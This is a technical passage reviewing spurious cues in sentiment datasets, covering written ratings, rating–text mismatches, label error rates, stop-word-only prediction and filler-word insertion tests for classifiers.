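| HTML code and review titles | Rotten Tomatoes snippets had HTML remnants, and the Amazon set includes titles | Present in the data; a link to the label plausible |

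The best evidence of spurious cues is for ratings written in the review text, such as "3 out of 10". Pang and colleagues removed these from their reviews in 2002, and Pang and Lee did the same for a separate set of 5,006 reviews by four critics, but IMDB reviews can still contain them. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) counted 245 reviews with a written rating in its IMDB data. It grouped the reviews by the words that most influenced a trained classifier, and in one group 98% of the reviews contained a written rating. With a method based on word statistics, the highest share in any group was 15%. The ratings therefore stood out more among the words that influenced the classifier than in the reviews' overall vocabulary.

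*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) found the same dependence on ratings. Its editing program searched for small changes that would reverse an IMDB classifier's prediction, and it tended to replace low ratings with high ones or high ratings with low ones. One edited review was still overwhelmingly positive, but the classifier called it negative. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) also treats ratings as a known artefact, citing earlier work in which changing them often flipped the label.

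A rating written in the review text is a problem because it nearly copies the label, so a classifier can get the review right without using the rest of it. The rating isn't spurious in the way that "the" is, because the writer included it to express an opinion. A bag-of-words model has more trouble using it, since "3 out of 10" and "10 out of 10" both contain "10", and "3" also occurs in "3 friends". A network that reads the words in order can use the whole phrase.

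Wang and Culotta's classifier gave large weights to the names of some actors and directors. A name also stands out in *Seeing stars*, which lists words that occurred more than 20 times in one critic's reviews, with at least half of those occurrences in one rating category. "Jennifer" met these criteria in the second-highest of four categories, but the reviews were about many different Jennifers, so no single actress explains the pattern. It may well be due to chance, and Pang and Lee didn't report whether their classifiers used the word.

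A sentiment classifier that counts words can pick up the length of a review through function words such as "the". According to *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, SST-2 sentences average 19 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and IMDB reviews 231. If one token in twenty is "the", an average IMDB review contains it 11 or 12 times and an average SST-2 sentence about once. A weight of +0.05 on "the" then adds almost 0.6 to the review's score but only 0.05 to the sentence's. The weight also adds more to long reviews than to short ones, which helps the classifier if long reviews in a collection tend to be favourable. Length can have less effect on scores in SST-2, where the features that *UNMASK* extracted centred on individual sentiment words such as "terrific" and "awful".

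### What a star rating measures

A star rating is the writer's verdict on the film or product, and the text may not contain all the reasons for it. Pang and Lee cite a critic, Dennis Schwartz, who admitted that his reviews sometimes suggest a higher or lower grade than the one he gave, because the grade also reflects an overall impression he may have failed to put into words.

Reviewers also use rating scales differently. Rotten Tomatoes said on its site that 2.5 stars out of 4 was always negative from Roger Ebert but could be positive or negative from some other critics, and that 2 out of 5 from one lenient critic could be positive. *Boost Phrase-level Polarity Labelling with Review-level Sentiment Classification* (2015), which used restaurant reviews, observed that many users give four stars regardless of what they write. A user who gives every restaurant four stars and starts every review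 with "honestly" could easily make that word a spurious cue for positive sentiment, because even the complaints would be labelled positive.

*Fault of Our Stars* (2026) classified the star rating and the text of each review as positive, neutral or negative, and found that the two disagreed in 3,005 reviews, or 18.6%. Of these mismatches, 38.4% had positive text with a neutral rating, the largest group, and 28.3% had neutral text with a positive rating. Because the mismatches are concentrated in particular combinations, they won't average out like random noise.

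The IMDB and Amazon sets leave out middle ratings, which removes many of these cases. The damaging cases are those where the text is positive and the stars are negative, or the reverse. Positive text with negative stars made up 3.7% of the mismatches. Negative text with neutral or positive stars made up 24.2%, and only some of those had positive stars. Reversals therefore made up between 0.7% and 5.2% of all the reviews.

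Such figures depend on how the researchers judged the text. *Beyond Stars* (2025) measured the gap in app reviews with VADER, a program that scores texts from a list of sentiment words. The paper warns that VADER calls too many app reviews neutral and has trouble with phrases like "not bad", so some of the gaps it finds will be errors. Middling ratings are also often accurate. *A study on text-score disagreement in online reviews* (2017) examined about 160,000 hotel reviews and found that those with a mismatch and a middle score mix praise and complaint. A two-class label can't represent that mixture, so dropping these reviews makes the labels cleaner, but it also makes the task easier than it is for a hotel that has to read every review.

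Readers can recover a lot of the information in a star rating from the words of the review. Pang and Lee tested this on themselves by reading pairs of reviews by the same critic, with the ratings removed, and judging which was more positive or whether they were equal. They measured the difference between ratings in notches, where a notch is half a star or 10 points out of 100.

| Difference in rating | Pairs judged correctly |
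|---|---|
| Three notches or more | 100% |
| Two notches | 83% |
| One notch | 69% |
| None | 55% |

The ratings of IMDB's positive and negative reviews differ by at least three points out of ten, which corresponds to three notches in Pang and Lee's test. Pang and Lee made no mistakes on 50 pairs of reviews that far apart, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. This is the best argument for how Maas and colleagues separated the two classes, but it is weakened by the fact that each pair came from a single critic, and IMDB's thousands of users don't share a scale.

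### How many labels are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) measured label errors in benchmark test sets, including IMDB's. They used fastText, a word-based classifier, to estimate the probability of each label for all 25,000 IMDB test reviews, and picked out the 1,310 where it most confidently disagreed with the given label. They then showed each of these reviews to five paid workers and counted the given label as an error if fewer than three agreed with it.

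The workers upheld the label in 585 cases and rejected it in 725, or 2.9% of the test set. These 725 are counted as errors, but a majority chose the opposite label in only 173 of them, or 0.7% of the test set. In the other 552, no answer got a majority. Most of the supposed errors are therefore reviews whose opinion readers couldn't agree on, even though the writer had given a clearly high or low rating.

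Northcutt and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the Amazon labels are wrong, based on a checked sample of 1,000 suspect reviews. Their selection differs from that of Zhang and colleagues because it leaves out two-star and four-star reviews and keeps three-star ones, so the figure doesn't apply exactly to Zhang and colleagues' dataset.

These rates are lower bounds because the workers saw only the reviews that the classifier had flagged. This matters particularly for spurious cues. If a complaint is mislabeled positive and contains many words that lean positive without expressing an opinion, a word-based classifier may also predict positive, and then nobody checks the label.

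The disputed reviews also limit what a high score can mean. A classifier that agreed with the readers wherever they reached a majority, and got half of the 552 disputed reviews right, would score 98.2% on the original IMDB labels. To do much better, it would have to predict ratings that readers could not infer from the text. A written score or a reviewer's habits would help with that more than a better understanding of the words. Accuracy on Amazon reviews was already close to this level in 2015, when the best network that Zhang and colleagues trained had an error rate of 4.93% on the two-class set, compared with 9.60% for a bag of words. Some of the remaining errors were probably in the labels.

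Northcutt and colleagues found a related effect in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. On 1,428 images whose wrong labels people could correct, the small network ResNet-18 ranked last of 34 networks when scored against the original labels and first when scored against the corrected ones. The larger networks had reproduced more of the errors. This shows that a model can score higher by predicting the mistakes in a dataset, though the study did not test whether larger language models do so with reviews.

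### Public test sets and other kinds of text

Large language models are trained on web text, so they may have already seen test reviews together with their labels. The IMDB set has been public since 2011, and its reviews appeared next to their ratings on the film site before that. This could plausibly inflate scores, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model memorized a review's label or inferred it from the text. Reviews written after a model's training data were collected would be a safer test.

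Tweets, survey answers and news comments, unlike reviews, rarely come with a rating by the writer, so other people have to read and label them, and those people don't always agree. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, ratings of the same phrase had an average variance of 9.7 on a 25-point scale, a typical spread of about three points.

Researchers can also write test sentences for a specific purpose. Socher and colleagues took 21 positive and 21 negative film sentences and negated each one, turning "It's just incredibly dull" into "It's definitely not dull". A classifier that reacts only to "dull" can't get both right. Such a set is good for finding one kind of mistake, but 42 pairs are too few to estimate accuracy precisely.

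Reviews remain useful partly because people wrote them for other customers, with the negation, digressions and mixed feelings that a classifier has to deal with in practice. Pang and Lee also had uses in mind for which the rating is the right target, such as ranking products by recommendation. A shop can reasonably use its customers' writing habits as evidence when predicting how many stars they will give, but those habits interfere when a company wants to know what its customers are complaining about.

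## How much stop words alone predict in review data

To test whether stop words like "the" and "of" correlate with a label, researchers can remove all other words from the reviews and check whether a classifier can still predict the ratings. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) did this with four sets of reviews in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*. BERT predicted the rating correctly for 69% of the IMDB reviews and 77% of the Yelp reviews, although a person would be able to infer very little from the remaining words.

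That is good evidence that stop words correlate with the labels. Liusie and colleagues also argue that models trained on whole reviews rely on these words, and that this reliance makes the models less accurate on other kinds of text. Their evidence for both claims is weaker.

### Predicting ratings from stop words

Liusie and colleagues used the stop list from NLTK, a Python library for processing text. They kept only the stop words in each review and shuffled them, so "A dull film, but the songs are not bad" might become "not the a are but". They then fine-tuned and tested BERT on reviews in this form. The shuffling probably did not affect BERT's predictions much. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) found that 75% to 90% of the correct predictions of BERT-based classifiers stayed the same when the input words were shuffled, across many language tasks.

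For comparison, Liusie and colleagues used a predictor that needs only counting:

score = Σ n(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

The sum runs over the words on the stop list. For each word w, n(w) is how often it occurs in the review, P(w) is its share of all stop words in positive training reviews, and Q(w) is its share in negative ones. This is naive Bayes with the vocabulary limited to the stop list, and it needs no constant term because the two labels are equally common.

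Take the review "Its plot is dull and the jokes are not funny", with invented frequencies for its six stop words:

| Word | Share in positive reviews | Share in negative reviews | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| its | 0.6% | 0.5% | +0.18 |
| is | 4.2% | 4.0% | +0.05 |
| and | 7.7% | 7.0% | +0.10 |
| the | 12.0% | 12.0% | 0 |
| are | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0 |
| not | 1.2% | 1.6% | −0.29 |

The log ratios add up to +0.04, so the predictor wrongly classifies the review as positive. With only six stop words, the score is close to zero. A review of several hundred words contains many more, and its score can be much further from zero.

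Liusie and colleagues balanced the labels in every dataset, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Besides the reviews, they used tweets labelled by emotion and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of text. Each BERT result comes from an ensemble of three models. Accuracies are in percent:

| Data | Log ratios, stop words only | BERT, stop words only | BERT, full text |
|---|---|---|---|
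| Yelp | 70.4 | 77.3 | 97.6 |
| IMDB | 64.3 | 68.7 | 94.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 60.4 | 60.5 | 85.2 |
| SST-2 | 62.4 | 60.3 | 92.4 |
| Tweets | 58.2 | 57.8 | 98.4 |
| BoolQ | 57.5 | 63.1 | 66.9 |

Chance does not explain any of the stop-word results. The smallest test set has 1,820 texts, and random guessing on that many would rarely score more than 2.3 points from 50%. But the Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2 results are nearly a single measurement, because SST-2 consists of Rotten Tomatoes snippets with new labels.

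Stop words predicted the label best in Yelp and IMDB reviews, which are much longer than the snippets and tweets. Length would help if many stop words are each slightly more common under one label, because a longer review contains more of these small clues. Yelp also had far more training data than IMDB (448,000 reviews against 20,000), so length may not be the whole explanation. BERT clearly beat the log ratios only on Yelp, IMDB and BoolQ. It can use combinations of stop words and the number that remain, which roughly indicates the review's length. Liusie and colleagues didn't test which of these it used.

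On IMDB, BERT scores 18.7 points above chance with only stop words and 44.2 points above chance with full reviews. These figures don't show that stop words supply 42% of its success on full reviews, because much of what they reveal about the rating may also be clear from words like "dull" and "wonderful". A model with the full text may therefore not need the stop words.

A retention plot shows how strongly the stop-word score and the label are related without using a cut-off at zero. To draw one, Liusie and colleagues sort the test reviews by score and, for every r from 0 to 1, plot the share of all positive reviews that falls within the lowest-scoring fraction r. If stop words had nothing to do with the label, the lowest-scoring 30% of reviews would contain about 30% of the positive ones, and the plot would be a straight diagonal line. If the score separated the labels perfectly, the line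 would stay at zero until r = 0.5 and then climb to 1.

IMDB falls between these extremes. If a score of zero splits its test reviews into equal halves, an accuracy of 64.3% means the lower half contains 35.7% of the positive reviews instead of 50%. The plots for the other datasets are also clearly off the diagonal.

### Opinion words on the stop list

Liusie and colleagues reason that a person can see no causal link between shuffled stop words and the label, so any success in predicting the label from them must come from spurious cues. Whether that is right depends on which words are on the list. The copy of NLTK's list in the Rust package *stopwords 0.1.1*, on Docs.rs, has 179 entries, including "not", "no", "nor", "don't", "wasn't", "but", "very", "too", "only" and "should've".

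The list that Liusie and colleagues used may differ in some entries, since versions vary. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026), which tests stop lists on legal texts, gives the length of NLTK's list as 198 words. The list that Liusie and colleagues used probably included "not", as do most of the 52 English lists that Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018) compared in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*.

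Unsurprisingly, "not" leans negative. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021) found more negations in negative reviews than in positive ones in every dataset it examined. Reviewers often put them before positive words, as in "not good". In *On the negativity of negation*, Potts (2015) describes negation in natural language as "persistently negative in the pragmatic sense". When the words are shuffled, a classifier can't determine what "not" negated, but the word is still evidence of a complaint.

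In principle, one such word could account for a result as large as those on the short texts. Suppose again that a dataset is balanced, and that 10% of its favourable sentences and 30% of its unfavourable ones contain "not". A rule that calls a sentence negative if it contains "not", and positive otherwise, correctly classifies 90% of the favourable sentences and 30% of the unfavourable ones, or 60% overall. All the stop words together are about as accurate on Rotten Tomatoes snippets. The frequencies of "not" here are invented, and the real difference may be smaller, but "no", "but", "too" and the contractions could add to the effect.

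Deleting the negation and emphasis words as well and retraining BERT would show how much the purely grammatical words contribute, but Liusie and colleagues don't report such a test. Their 68.7% for IMDB is therefore best read as the combined effect of negation, emphasis and words like "the", in unknown proportions.

How much negation remained in the input depends on how the text was split into words, which Liusie and colleagues don't report. Many programs split "doesn't" into "does" and "n't", and Nothman and colleagues found "n't" on only one of the 52 stop word lists. If the text was split this way before filtering, negative contractions lost their negation, though "not" and "no" survived.

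Stop lists also vary widely. The 52 lists contain 2,066 different words in total, but only 64 of these appear on more than 80% of the lists. Scikit-learn, another popular Python library, includes "very" but not "really", and its maintainers didn't explain why because they didn't know how the list had been compiled. An accuracy reported for "stop words" is therefore specific to the list used. NLTK's list contains "just" but neither "really" nor "honestly", so the experiment leaves out many filler words.

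### Whether models use stop words when they have the whole review

Naive Bayes certainly uses stop words, because it gives them practically the same weights when trained on whole reviews as when trained on stop words alone. BERT has no such weights to inspect, so it is harder to tell whether it uses them.

BERT's success with stop words alone doesn't show that it relies on them when given full reviews. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the same kind of inference on SNLI's sentence pairs. RoBERTa was right 70% of the time when given only the second sentence of each pair, which should have been impossible to judge alone, and 91% when given both. The paper concludes that models given both sentences do use the first, although the 70% score might suggest that they mostly ignore it.

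Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether a RoBERTa model trained on sentence pairs used the first sentence of each pair. They rewrote that sentence in 300 pairs so that the correct answer changed, and left the second sentence as it was. They chose pairs that a word-counting model or a model using only the second sentence had classified correctly. The RoBERTa model gave the new correct answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, but in only 42% when the answer changed from "neither" to "follows". So the model had learned to use the first sentence most of the time, even though its training data contained a strong cue it could have relied on instead.

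A poor score on partial input doesn't show that a model ignores spurious cues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) constructed data in which each label corresponded to a pair of code words, one in each sentence. A model given both sentences could easily exploit the pairs, but a model given only one could not, because neither code word predicted the label alone. Similarly, deleting all content words hides any cue that combines a stop word with a particular content word.

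Liusie and colleagues tried to measure reliance more directly by training models on whole IMDB reviews and testing them on shuffled stop words. They compared BERT with a randomly initialised transformer, a network of the same design that had no pretraining and learned only from the labelled reviews. They also tested both models on Rotten Tomatoes snippets and on the tweets:

| Model and test input | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Tweets |
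|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full text | 94.2 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| BERT, stop words only | 57.7 | 53.7 | 50.0 |
| No pretraining, full text | 88.2 | 73.7 | 59.1 |
| No pretraining, stop words only | 60.0 | 57.3 | 50.5 |

BERT's 57.7% on IMDB shows that it learned something about stop words from training on whole reviews, though it scores much higher, 68.7%, when trained on stop words alone. The network without pretraining did slightly better with stop words though it was worse on full text, which fits the idea that it depends on them more. But jumbled stop words look nothing like the reviews these models were trained on, so the models may handle them differently from ordinary prose. A model that had correctly learned to associate "not" with complaints would also score above 50%.

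Liusie and colleagues also used retention plots to test models on ordinary text. They sorted the texts by stop-word score as before, always using the frequencies from IMDB's training reviews, but counted the texts that a model classified as positive instead of those labelled positive. If the model's curve is further from the diagonal than the curve for the true labels, its predictions follow the stop-word score more closely than the labels do. On the tweets, the curve for the network without pretraining was clearly further from the diagonal than the true-label curve, while BERT's was only slightly further.

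This is the best evidence in the study that a model applied learned associations with stop words to new text, but it mainly concerns the model nobody would choose to use. It is also only a correlation, since tweets with low stop-word scores may contain other words that the network had learned to treat as negative. Ruling that out requires changing only the stop words.

*UNMASK* used a language model to rewrite reviews without certain opinion words, such as "superb" and "stupid", while preserving the opinion, and measured how far BERT's predicted probability moved. It tested eight groups of words on IMDB and five on SST-2, all strongly correlated with the labels. In a single training run of BERT, the probability moved by an average of 0.67 percentage points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2, and none of the effects was statistically significant. This shows that a model can depend very little on particular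 words even when they correlate strongly with the labels. But the rewritten reviews expressed the same opinion in other words, and the test didn't include stop words, so we can't conclude from it whether BERT ignores "the".

BERT, with 110 million parameters, is old and very small by current standards. There seems to be no equally direct test on reviews for the large language models of 2025 and 2026. The closest later work is about literary style. Hicke and Mimno (*Looking for the Inner Music*, 2025) fine-tuned models including the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 to recognise the author or genre of passages of 20 to 50 words from novels. In the model they examined more closely, stop words mattered no more than content words, and pronouns were the most important stop words. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) replaced every content word with a marker and trained models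 on the remaining text to study how function words contribute to an author's style.

This makes it plausible that newer models can detect a reviewer's style or a film's genre from stop words, and either could correlate with ratings. It doesn't show that they use such cues to judge sentiment. A model that is only prompted for a label also has less opportunity to learn correlations specific to IMDB, unless its pretraining text included the reviews with their ratings.

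### Whether stop words explain the losses on other texts

After training on IMDB, BERT lost 12.1 points on Rotten Tomatoes and 23.0 on the tweets. The network without pretraining lost 14.5 and 29.1. Liusie and colleagues attribute part of these losses to associations between stop words and sentiment that the models had learned from IMDB and that no longer hold in the new data.

Most of the accuracy BERT loses when it is trained on IMDB and tested on Rotten Tomatoes may be due to harder texts. When Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on Rotten Tomatoes itself, it reached only 85.2%, 9.0 points below its IMDB result. The remaining 3.1 points of the loss would come from all the differences between training on IMDB and training on the Rotten Tomatoes snippets, including vocabulary and length. The comparison is rough because the Rotten Tomatoes training set was less than half the size of the IMDB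 one.

The tweets aren't hard to classify in that sense, since BERT scored 98.4% after training on them, but their labels mean something different from review labels. Liusie and colleagues counted love, joy and surprise as positive, and fear, sadness and anger as negative. A tweet expressing fear is therefore negative, even though someone who calls a horror film frightening may be recommending it. A model can lose accuracy on the tweets by applying what it correctly learned about film reviews.

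A further experiment, which trained models on Yelp and tested them on SST-2, fits the stop-word explanation even less well. On full text, BERT's accuracy fell from 97.6% on Yelp to 87.8% on SST-2, and that of the network without pretraining fell from 93.0% to 71.4%. Given only stop words, however, the network without pretraining classified 58.3% of the SST-2 sentences correctly, compared with 65.0% of the Yelp reviews. BERT reached just 60.3% when trained on SST-2's own stop words. A network trained on restaurant and business reviews could thus use most of the information that SST-2's stop words carry about its labels.

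Liusie and colleagues read their retention plot as showing that Yelp's stop-word bias no longer holds in SST-2, which is hard to reconcile with that 58.3%. Associations that point to the right label more often than the wrong one probably didn't cause most of a 21.6-point fall, though they could still cause errors in individual sentences by outweighing better evidence. Negation would explain why these associations carry over, because people write "not good" about both restaurants and films.

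Comparing BERT with the other network can't isolate the effect of stop words either. Pretraining also teaches a model about words that never occur in the IMDB reviews, which should help it on tweets whether or not it relies on "the". A more informative experiment would train the same model with and without the correlations between stop words and sentiment labels, then compare how much accuracy each version loses on new text. Liusie and colleagues state in their abstract that stop words aren't needed for good accuracy on data like the training set, but their tables include no model trained without stop words.

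## Adding filler words to the test set only

If a trained classifier has learned to associate "honestly" with positive or negative reviews, adding the word to a review should change the score even though the opinion stays the same. To test this, an experimenter runs each held-out review through the classifier twice, once as written and once with the filler added, without retraining the classifier. The experimenter compares each review only with itself, so differences in topic or opinion words between reviews can't explain a change in score, although they could explain the results in the retention plots.

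### Choosing the words and the controls

The fillers are chosen by their weights in the classifier. Wang and Culotta took every word with an absolute weight above 1.0 as a candidate, which gave 366 words for their film-review data. That cut-off works for names like "Spielberg", but it would miss a function word with a weight of 0.05 that occurs a dozen times per review, so a test of function words needs a lower cut-off.

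The experimenter keeps only the filler words from these candidates. That excludes "not", which *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) counts as necessary for prediction. "Honestly" and "basically" are filler in most sentences. "Just" is riskier, because "just a good film" is fainter praise than "a good film".

The test also needs a control word, similar to the filler but with a weight near zero. If "honestly" has a weight of +0.7 and "frankly" has a weight of 0.0, each review gets one version with "honestly" and one with "frankly", in the same place and the same number of times. The predictions that change with "frankly" show how much adding any word affects the classifier. A filler with a negative weight is a useful extra control because it should shift predictions the other way.

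The experimenter has to choose the filler words before looking at the test reviews. If an experimenter tries 200 fillers on those reviews and reports the five that change the most predicted labels, some of the five will have made the list by luck, and their effect will be smaller on new reviews.

Finally, people have to confirm that the opinion is unchanged, ideally without knowing which version is the original. *TextFlint* (2021), a toolkit for altering test texts, includes a transformation that inserts an adverb before a verb. For each transformation and task, three native speakers rated the plausibility and grammar of 100 pairs of original and altered texts from 1 to 5. Neither score would reveal an adverb that changes the opinion, since "I barely enjoyed it" is as plausible and grammatical as "I enjoyed it".

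### What a linear classifier must do

For logistic regression on word counts, the result is simple arithmetic. Adding k copies of a word with weight w to a review that scores s gives a new score of s + kw. If w is positive, the label changes from negative to positive exactly when

−kw < s ≤ 0

One copy of a word with positive weight w therefore flips only reviews that score between −w and 0, from negative to positive. Flipping a review that scores −3.0 takes eight copies of a word with weight 0.4, since 3.0/0.4 = 7.5. If the classifier records only whether a word is present, extra copies have no effect, so this word can't flip that review.

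For such a classifier, anyone who has the held-out scores can thus predict the outcome without inserting the word. If 40 of 1,000 reviews score between −0.4 and 0, one copy of the word will flip those 40, except any that already contain it if the classifier only records presence. The test only converts the word's weight into a number of changed labels. The human check is still informative, because the weight and scores don't determine whether a reader would give the edited review the same label.

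Length normalisation makes the effect depend on the rest of the review. Suppose the classifier uses each word's share of the text instead of its count. In a review of N words, with b as the constant, k added copies change the score by

k(w − (s − b)) / (N + k)

Weights are larger here because shares are small. In a 100-word review, a word with a weight of 40 adds 0.4 to the score each time it occurs. The formula contains s − b because an extra word dilutes all the others. Even a placebo with a weight of zero moves the score towards b, and it can flip the label if the score and b have opposite signs.

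If b is zero, the 100-word review that scores −3.0 still needs eight copies of the filler word, because dividing by the length can't change the sign of the total. A 300-word review with the same average score per word needs 23.

TF-IDF also multiplies each word's share by a factor that is larger for rarer words. By the formula above, a word found in one review out of 50 gets a factor of 3.9, and a word found in 99 out of 100 gets 0.01. Adding "the" therefore barely changes the score unless its weight is enormous, which regularisation discourages. With TF-IDF, experimenters should rank fillers by how far one insertion moves the score, because the weight alone can mislead.

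### Flip rate, score change and accuracy

The flip rate is the share of reviews whose predicted label changes. The mean score change is the average of the new score minus the old one, and the accuracy change is the new accuracy minus the old. The same test can look very different depending on which measure is used.

In the example with raw counts, all 1,000 scores rise by 0.4 and 40 labels flip from negative to positive, a flip rate of 4%. Before the insertion, the classifier gave each of those 40 reviews a 0.40 to 0.50 probability of being positive. If its probabilities are accurate, about 18 of the 40 are positive and 22 are negative. The flips therefore correct 18 labels and make 22 wrong, so accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. Flips typically cancel like this because a classifier is wrong nearly as often as it is right close to the boundary.

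McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired results like these, ignores the 960 reviews whose labels stayed the same and compares the 22 with the 18. If spoiling and correcting were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 64% of the time. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that "honestly" made no difference.

Comparing the filler with the placebo is more informative. Suppose the classifier is now a neural network, in which a placebo can flip labels too, and that the same 1,000 reviews give these invented counts:

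| | Placebo flips the label | Placebo doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Filler flips the label** | 8 | 32 |
| **Filler doesn't** | 4 | 956 |

The filler has a flip rate of 4.0% and the placebo 1.2%. In 36 reviews only one of the two words flips the label, and in 32 of these it is the filler. If the words were equally disruptive, so uneven a split would come up about twice in a million tries. (An experimenter who tests 20 fillers should divide the significance threshold by 20.)

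*Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) defines a related measure, a word's "single-word flip capability", as the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier gets wrong when the word replaces some other word in the text. This measure is unsuitable for fillers, because replacing a word like "wonderful" may also change the opinion. The paper also defines a classifier's robustness as one minus the average of this measure over the vocabulary. This average can hide a few very strong cues. If 50 words in a vocabulary of 10,000 could each flip 60% of the texts and the rest none, robustness would still be 99.7%.

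### CheckList

The best-known tests of this general kind are in CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) and based on methods for testing software. An invariance test in CheckList makes a change that should not affect the label and counts how often the prediction changes. *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?* (2021) points out that it doesn't matter whether the original prediction was correct, so the texts need no labels.

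Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2. The test texts were tweets about airlines. Failure rates are in percent:

| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange neutral words such as "the" for similar ones | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
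| Add random links and user names | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Switch people's names | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |

The first row is the most relevant to function words. The researchers used a language model to replace words such as "the" and "that" with others that fit the sentence. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) states that "the", "and", "of" and "to" should be irrelevant to sentiment. These replacements changed the prediction more often than a typo did in all five systems, but the difference was small for Amazon. Some replacements also altered the meaning slightly. In one failure, a traveller who was "concerned that" they were about to fly became "concerned when" they were about to fly.

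The second row is closer to an insertion test, and it shows why a placebo matters. A random user name such as "@pi9QDK" can't have been correlated with either label in the training data, though the presence of a link or user name might have been. Adding such strings still changed a quarter of Amazon's predictions. These systems evidently react to many kinds of changes to the input, so the failures in the first row can't all count as evidence of learned word cues.

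CheckList also includes tests in which the score should move in a known direction. When Ribeiro and colleagues added plainly negative phrases such as "You are lame", Google's score became more positive by over 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. An insertion test should include a few opinion phrases like this, because any result for fillers is hard to interpret if the classifier handles these phrases wrongly.

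An invariance test counts a failure only if the prediction changes and the probability also moves by more than 0.1. This threshold would exclude many effects of weak cues. In a two-class logistic regression, a weight of 0.4 moves the probability by just under 0.1 at most, from about 0.450 to 0.550. The word that flipped 40 of the 1,000 reviews in the earlier example would therefore have a failure rate of zero.

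CheckList helps find faults even in products that companies already test heavily. The team behind Microsoft's service used it to find many previously unknown bugs in a session of about five hours. But CheckList doesn't choose words by their learned weight, so its failure rates can't show whether a classifier reacts more to the words it has associated with a label.

Later toolkits have the same limitation. *ER-Test* (2022) applied a test with paraphrased neutral words to sentiment models trained in different ways, and found average failure rates between 5.4% and 7.1%. *NL-Augmenter* (2021) offers 117 ways to alter text, including one called "Filler Word Augmentation", but it averaged the effects on RoBERTa models' scores by category. Word-level changes lowered scores by an average of 5.8% on SST-2 and 2.4% on IMDB. These averages cover 30 and 25 different alterations respectively, so they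 are weak evidence about fillers.

### The closest published test

Nobody seems to have published the full test, with fillers chosen by weight and a matched placebo, for a bag-of-words classifier of reviews. In the closest study, *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019) examined classifiers meant to help outreach workers spot aggressive tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago before the posts led to violence. They had noticed that the best existing model relied on stop words such as "a" and "on" in at least 10% of the tweets it classified as aggressive.

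To choose words, they trained a logistic regression on single words and went through the roughly 300 that had a positive weight for aggression. They kept words that fit into many tweets and that their experts did not use to judge aggression. For each word, they used a language model to find the most natural place for it in every tweet, then kept the 800 tweets where the insertion sounded most natural. The table gives the number of those 800 that changed from non-aggressive to aggressive, averaged over several training runs and rounded:

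| Added word | Weight in the logistic regression | Support vector machine | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| basically | 1.67 | 206 | 4 | 7 |
| into | 1.18 | 118 | 22 | 27 |
| on | 0.85 | 121 | 36 | 40 |
| a | 0.57 | 44 | 27 | 16 |
| of | 0.07 | 37 | 19 | 13 |
| in | 0.04 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| do | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The support vector machine is the closest of the three to a bag-of-words model, since it uses single words, parts of speech and emotion scores. Adding "on" made it classify another 121 of the 800 tweets (15%) as aggressive. Only 6.7% of the labelled tweets are aggressive, so these false alarms would probably outnumber the truly aggressive tweets by more than two to one.

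"In" and "do" have weights near zero and caused few flips, so they serve as unplanned controls. "Of" is an exception, with a weight of only 0.07 but 37 flips in the support vector machine. The weights come from a separate logistic regression, and the support vector machine may well have learned a larger one for "of". Each word also had its own set of 800 tweets, and some sets may have been easier to flip.

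For most of these words, the convolutional network and the LSTM (a network that reads words in order) flipped fewer predictions than the support vector machine, and the words ranked differently by number of flips. "Basically" had the largest weight in the table but flipped the convolutional network's prediction on only 4 tweets, compared with 36 for "on". Weights from a linear model are therefore a poor guide to which words affect a network's predictions. A better way to choose fillers for a network would be to try many words on a separate set of texts and keep those that change its predictions most.

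The study also found that two models with similar scores differed in how often filler words changed their predictions. Another LSTM, whose training also included words highlighted by experts, scored 69.8 on a combined measure of missed and false detections, and the convolutional network scored 69.4. Adding "on" changed that LSTM's predictions for 23 tweets and the convolutional network's for 36. Adding "a" changed 14 and 27, respectively.

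Zhong and colleagues drew the tweets from the same labelled collection that supplied the weights, and the models had probably seen many of these tweets in training. A stricter test would use new tweets. Still, the effect in the support vector machine is large enough that luck probably doesn't explain it for words like "basically" and "on".

### Whether stuffed reviews are too unnatural to matter

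Real reviews don't contain eight copies of "honestly", and a neural network may respond unpredictably to such strange text. Logistic regression on word counts doesn't have this problem, because a word adds the same amount to the score whether the text is strange or normal. For a network, experimenters can compare the filler with a placebo repeated eight times. The placebo makes the text just as strange, so any effect of the filler beyond the placebo's must come from something else about the word. Experimenters can also report the flip rate for a single copy as the main result, and use repeated copies only to measure how far a review is from the decision boundary.

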